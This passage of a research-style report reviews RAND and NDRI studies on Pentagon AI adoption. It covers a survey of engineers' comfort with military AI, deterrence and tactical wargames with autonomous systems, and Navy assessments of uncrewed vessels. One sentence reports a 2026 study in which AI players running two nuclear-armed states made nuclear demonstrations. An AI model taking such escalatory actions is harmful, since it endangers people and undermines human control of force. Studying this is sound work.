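The enterprise forecast looks somewhat optimistic. Advana is the best evidence for it, but heavy use by senior officials doesn't show use across the Department. GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots to the Department's workforce, opened only in December 2025, about a year later than RAND had forecast. Giving everyone access to a chatbot also falls short of what RAND meant by use at scale. Companies built the chatbots' general-purpose models for the commercial market and the Pentagon bought access to them, a route RAND had not described, so their arrival is weak evidence of whether the Department's own investments since 2019 produced results on schedule.

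Mission-support AI has done better. RAND's main example was Project Maven, and by August 2025 Breaking Defense was describing the Maven Smart System as widely used at high levels of the Department. One successful system does not show that mission-support AI in general is in use at scale, but it is consistent with the forecast so far.

The Pentagon's ambitions for operational AI exceed what it is organized to do. In *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'*, Vincent (2026) reported in October that Owen West had stepped aside as head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, to help steer the creation of an autonomous warfare command. West would report directly to Secretary Hegseth, which puts this effort closer to him than the Department's main AI office is. DefenseScoop reported in December that an internal memo set 1 October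 2027 as the target date for the command to begin operating.

RAND's forecast would be proved wrong only if the services were routinely using newer forms of AI in most kinds of combat systems before the end of 2029. Individual weapons already in service would not disprove it, because RAND expected some operational uses to arrive early. A command that does not yet exist is also poor evidence that the Department uses autonomous weapons at scale.

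## What a survey, wargames and technology reviews added

The 2019 assessment drew on officials, executives and academics. It provided little evidence about how ordinary engineers felt about military work, or how commanders would behave once both sides had machines making decisions. RAND researchers studied the first question with a survey and the second with two wargames. Separate reviews for the Navy examined what uncrewed vessels could usefully do.

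NDRI may not have done all of this work. It conducted the 2013 Navy study, according to the study's preface. It probably conducted the survey too, since both sponsors, the JAIC and the Office of Net Assessment, bought other work through NDRI. RAND's summaries of the two wargames do not name a center, so another part of RAND may have run them.

### What software engineers thought of military AI

Under pressure from its engineers, Google gave up its work on Project Maven and left the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract. Some people Tarraf and colleagues interviewed in 2019 worried that other companies might also avoid military work. Nobody knew how widely engineers shared the protesters' views. *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*, the U.S. Department of Defense's application for federal permission to run the survey, described published commentary as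 based mostly on anecdotes and writers' preconceptions. The Department expected to spend $650,000 over 18 months and collect 4,000 responses, each taking about 15 minutes.

In a recruitment plan with the same title as the finished report, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, Ryseff proposed surveying 500 employees each at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He also wanted to survey 500 graduates of the ten top-ranked computer science departments, several hundred engineers at defense contractors, and 1,000 ordinary adults to show whether engineers differed from the public.

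RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* came out in 2022, the year the JAIC ceased to exist. RAND surveyed 1,178 people for it between December 2020 and April 2021, according to ExecutiveGov. The main findings cover employees of three Silicon Valley corporations, software engineers at defense contractors, and computer science alumni, but the comparison with the general public is missing.

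Respondents read short scenarios in which the military used AI and rated how comfortable they were with each. The scenarios varied in how far the people involved were from the battlefield, how destructive the action was and how closely a human supervised the algorithm. This was better than asking whether people approved of "military AI", because that phrase covers uses as different as auditing invoices and choosing whom to kill.

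The answers depended heavily on how AI would be used. Respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with protective and non-battlefield uses, according to *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, in which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compared this survey with its own earlier one. These uses included auditing financial transactions, helping after natural disasters, managing supply chains and shooting down uncrewed weapons. But 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. Many were also concerned about AI that recommended lethal force and left the decision to a person.

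RAND's own summary, reprinted in *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, a page from Argentina's defense university (UNDEF), reports that about a third of the Silicon Valley employees were uncomfortable with lethal uses. This is compatible with the 71% figure, which covers respondents from every group and refers only to killing without supervision. But a reader who saw only the lower figure could badly underestimate the objection to fully autonomous weapons.

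The three groups had similar views on national security in general. More than three-quarters of each group saw China and Russia as serious threats, and nearly 90% of all respondents thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies. But almost 20% of the contractors' engineers had served in the armed forces, compared with less than 2% of the Silicon Valley respondents. Technology workers trusted the chief executives of technology companies almost as little as they trusted elected officials.

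RAND concluded that there was no apparent "unbridgeable divide" between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon. The biggest weakness in the evidence is the survey's response rate, which CSET gives as 1.1%. That implies RAND approached more than 100,000 people. Those who answered may differ from those who did not, and nobody can tell in which direction. Engineers who dislike the Pentagon might ignore a survey it paid for, or they might answer in order to voice their objections.

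RAND found that a third of the Silicon Valley engineers who responded were uncomfortable with lethal uses. If uncomfortable engineers were half as likely to respond as everyone else, the share among all engineers would be about half. If they were twice as likely to respond, it would be about a fifth. The order of the scenarios, from auditing to unsupervised killing, is more trustworthy than the percentages because the same people rated the whole range.

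CSET's own 2019 survey had a similar problem. It got 164 responses from professionals with AI skills, a response rate of 1.4%. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Of the respondents, 38% were positive about working on Defense Department projects, 40% were neutral and the rest were negative. The biggest attraction was cutting-edge research on complex problems, and the most convincing reason to refuse, chosen by 59%, was the risk of causing harm. In an experiment built into the survey, respondents were more comfortable with humanitarian projects than with battlefield ones.

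In its survey, RAND asked whether people were comfortable with the military using AI in certain ways, while CSET asked whether they would work on such projects themselves. An engineer might accept that the Navy needs targeting software and still refuse to write it. CSET treats its question as a measure of behavior, but a stated willingness to take a job is still an attitude. CSET also concludes that most professionals in both surveys were comfortable with military work and willing to do it. In CSET's own survey, that is true only if the 40% who were neutral count as willing.

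By 2026 the dispute had moved from engineers to their employers. Anthropic refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter urging their companies to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Because employees chose whether to sign, the letter is weak evidence of what the average employee thought. But the signatories objected to autonomous weapons, the use that made RAND's respondents most uncomfortable.

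A poll from the same dispute partly makes up for the missing public baseline. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports on a survey of 1,976 American adults conducted on 25 February 2026. Asked about AI-controlled weapons, 49% supported researching them without deploying them, and 21% favored deployment. The question differs from RAND's and was asked five years later, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they suggest that unease about autonomous weapons is not limited to software engineers.

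Even if RAND is right that most engineers accept most military uses, its survey may be a poor guide to whether the Pentagon will get the technology it wants, because it does not measure the influence of a protesting minority or of the company itself. Google's protesters did not need a majority to change the company's plans, and in 2026 Anthropic made the decision as a company.

RAND recommended starting with cooperation against cyberattacks, which more than two-thirds of each group considered a critical threat. It also suggested bringing engineers together with military operators and discussing in detail how the Department would use AI. A companion study, *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley* (Voss and Ryseff, 2022), looked for common ground by analyzing the language of official documents. The two sides differed most on a sense of duty, and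 the Pentagon was much more hierarchical. They were closest on "clan" culture, one of the study's five standard types, and fairly close on "adhocracy", which favors innovation and agility. Official documents are better evidence of how leaders want their organizations to be than of how people in them behave.

### A wargame about deterrence

RAND used a wargame to explore what happens to deterrence when machines make some of the decisions, and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from doing something by convincing it that the harm or risk to itself would be too great. It depends on each side reading the other correctly.

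Yuna Wong, the lead author, described the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In a future where China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every country had AI and autonomous weapons. Wong's team wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made the decisions.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation, published an account of the main moves:

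1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for supporting decisions. The carrier was not very modern, so this had little effect.
2. Japan and the United States held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defenses to fully autonomous. China only watched.
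3. On the instructions of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. The allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, causing the first deaths.
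6. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The American side said that it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

Before the wargame, Wong's team wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. At first, that is roughly what happened, but Wong said it was "a different game" after the first people died.

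RAND attributed the escalation partly to who made the decisions and who was in danger. China let machines decide but put people at risk, which RAND considered the most dangerous combination. The other side could not interpret the machines' moves, and when people died, China had a strong reason to retaliate. The United States and Japan mostly had people make the decisions and put machines at risk. This was less likely to cause escalation, but it let China set the pace.

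RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, so the arrangement that makes accidental escalation less likely may also weaken deterrence. The players changed their weapons' autonomy settings to show resolve, but an opponent may not notice such a signal. In the game, China did not react when the allies set their missile defenses to fully autonomous.

RAND listed the speed of autonomous systems as a cause of inadvertent escalation, but the sequence of moves supports this less than it supports RAND's other explanations. The allies could not make sense of the one-ship blockade, China may have thought that sinking an uncrewed ship carried little risk, and the allies decided to sink the submarine only after concluding that China's behavior was unacceptable. Misunderstanding and the low perceived risk of attacking uncrewed ships seem to explain much of the escalation.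 Many specialists still fear speed most. In the Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 survey, *AI and the Future of National Security*, national security professionals ranked AI pushing decisions beyond human command as the top military risk. Their ranking is an opinion, and neither the survey nor the game tested the danger.

A single game can reveal a chain of events that nobody had thought of. Wong quoted Thomas Schelling, the economist and RAND wargamer, who said that even intelligent people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. But a single game cannot show how likely the chain is. The machines were imaginary, so their behavior depended on what the designers and players assumed. Different players might have ignored the destroyer or spared the submarine. RAND also did not report a second game with the same crisis and no AI, which would have helped separate the effect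 of the machines from that of a hostile scenario.

Other researchers have tried to get around some of these limits. CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran a series of crisis games in early 2023 as a randomized trial, which it reports in *Algorithmic Stability*. The players, who had at least ten years of national security experience, received different amounts of information about how far a rival power had adopted AI. CSIS could therefore compare groups, which RAND could not do. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. To the researchers' surprise, the countries avoided war, but they made nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson think nobody yet knows where escalation by AI comes from.

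### A tabletop battle with robotic vehicles

Danielle Tarraf, who led the 2019 assessment, also ran a smaller and more practical wargame. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game about ground combat. In the game, American and Russian forces fought at company level, typically 100 to 200 soldiers.

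The researchers changed the game's rules and the statistics that determine combat results. They added robotic combat vehicles, some driven remotely and others fully autonomous, and gave vehicles AI for situational awareness. The new rules also covered weaknesses, such as vulnerability to jamming. The participants played a baseline game and then one with AI.

Some of the rules followed the Army's evolving plans. But according to the journal version, which Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, the researchers also included vehicles that could find, identify and attack targets without human intervention, which the Army did not envision at the time.

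The remotely operated vehicles had clear disadvantages against both autonomous and crewed vehicles, which opponents found easy to exploit. Players sent robotic vehicles ahead as armed scouts and often used them as bait. Both sides changed how they used the machines as they discussed what the machines could and could not do.

Using robots as bait makes sense once a battle has started, because a commander can locate the enemy without losing a crew. The deterrence game suggests that the same willingness to lose machines could be dangerous in a crisis, before fighting starts, if each side treats attacks on them as low-risk.

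The comparison between remote control and autonomy is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers wrote the rules that determined how well the autonomous vehicles worked, so the vehicles' advantage partly reflects an assumption that engineers can build them. In the 2019 assessment, AI for combat was more than ten years from use at scale. The Russian side could also stay in place because the forces in the game had limited reconnaissance and artillery. In a real battle, staying still could be much more dangerous.

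Tarraf and colleagues claimed only that a game like this brings soldiers and engineers together and could help the people who write requirements for new weapons ask for something engineers can build. The experiment supports that well enough, since the players identified weaknesses that commanders would want fixed before accepting such vehicles.

### Uncrewed vessels and intelligence work

Several years earlier, NDRI had studied a similar tradeoff between remote control and autonomy at sea. In *U.S. Navy Employment Options for Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (2013), RAND's Scott Savitz and colleagues asked which Navy jobs suited surface vessels without a crew. The Navy's Assessment Division sponsored the work.

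The team first surveyed the market and found 63 uncrewed vessels that had been tested and demonstrated, most of them no more than 11 meters long. It then considered 62 naval missions and functions, worked out how an uncrewed vessel might perform each one, and had expert panels refine the ideas. For every mission, the team recorded the likely effects on risk, cost and effectiveness, whether an aircraft or submarine would do better, and how mature the technology was.

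They rated 27 of the 62 as "highly suitable". Only seven, including minesweeping and collecting environmental data in safe waters, could rely on technology that was on the market or close to it. Another 12 needed emerging technology, and eight, such as finding and destroying mines autonomously without stopping, needed technology at a very early stage.

The main advantages of surface vessels are endurance and payload. They can burn fuel, while uncrewed submarines generally depend on batteries or fuel cells, and they don't need energy to stay afloat, as aircraft do to stay in the air. A seven-meter inflatable boat can carry about 700 kilograms, compared with 500 for a Predator drone with an 11-meter wingspan. Surface vessels can also use sensors and communicate both above and below the water. Aircraft are better for missions that depend most on speed, and submarines are better for those that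 depend most on stealth.

Savitz and colleagues described the main technical constraint as a "control triangle" of autonomy, reliable communications and complexity. As a mission or its surroundings become more complex, a vessel needs more autonomy, a better link to its operators or both. If an enemy can jam the link, the vessel has to rely more on autonomy. Jamming also makes remote control risky for combat vehicles on land. Software developed for drones in the air or underwater would help only partly, because surface vessels also have to cope with waves and follow the rules for avoiding collisions.

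The researchers doubted that uncrewed systems would save money. These systems still need people to operate and maintain them, sometimes more than a crewed equivalent would. Costs would probably rise for some time, because the new vessels would at first add to the fleet instead of replacing warships, which can do several jobs at once. The Navy would also have to decide which of its professional communities would own them.

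The study was qualitative, and the team acknowledged that its ratings were partly subjective. It consulted many Navy offices, but also companies with a commercial interest in the findings, such as Lockheed Martin and SeaRobotics. The team rated using an uncrewed vessel itself as a weapon only "possibly suitable", which now looks cautious because Ukraine has used explosive drone boats to damage and sink Russian warships since 2022. But the rating was for the US Navy, which has many other means of attacking ships.

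*Advancing autonomous systems* (Martin, Tarraf and Whitmore, 2019) returned to the subject for the Navy, reviewing current and future technology for uncrewed maritime vehicles. The 2013 argument that such vehicles would supplement crewed ones is similar to how the Atlantic Council, a think tank, describes long-range undersea drones, as cheap and expendable but lacking the speed, endurance and versatility of crewed attack submarines.

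NDRI has published much less work for intelligence agencies. In 2016 it studied the roles of data scientists at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies intelligence to the Pentagon and the armed forces. Staffing and organization are easier to discuss in public than what the agency's algorithms look for or how often they are wrong. NDRI no longer has a unit specifically for intelligence, and because so much of this work is classified, outsiders cannot tell how much of it concerns AI.
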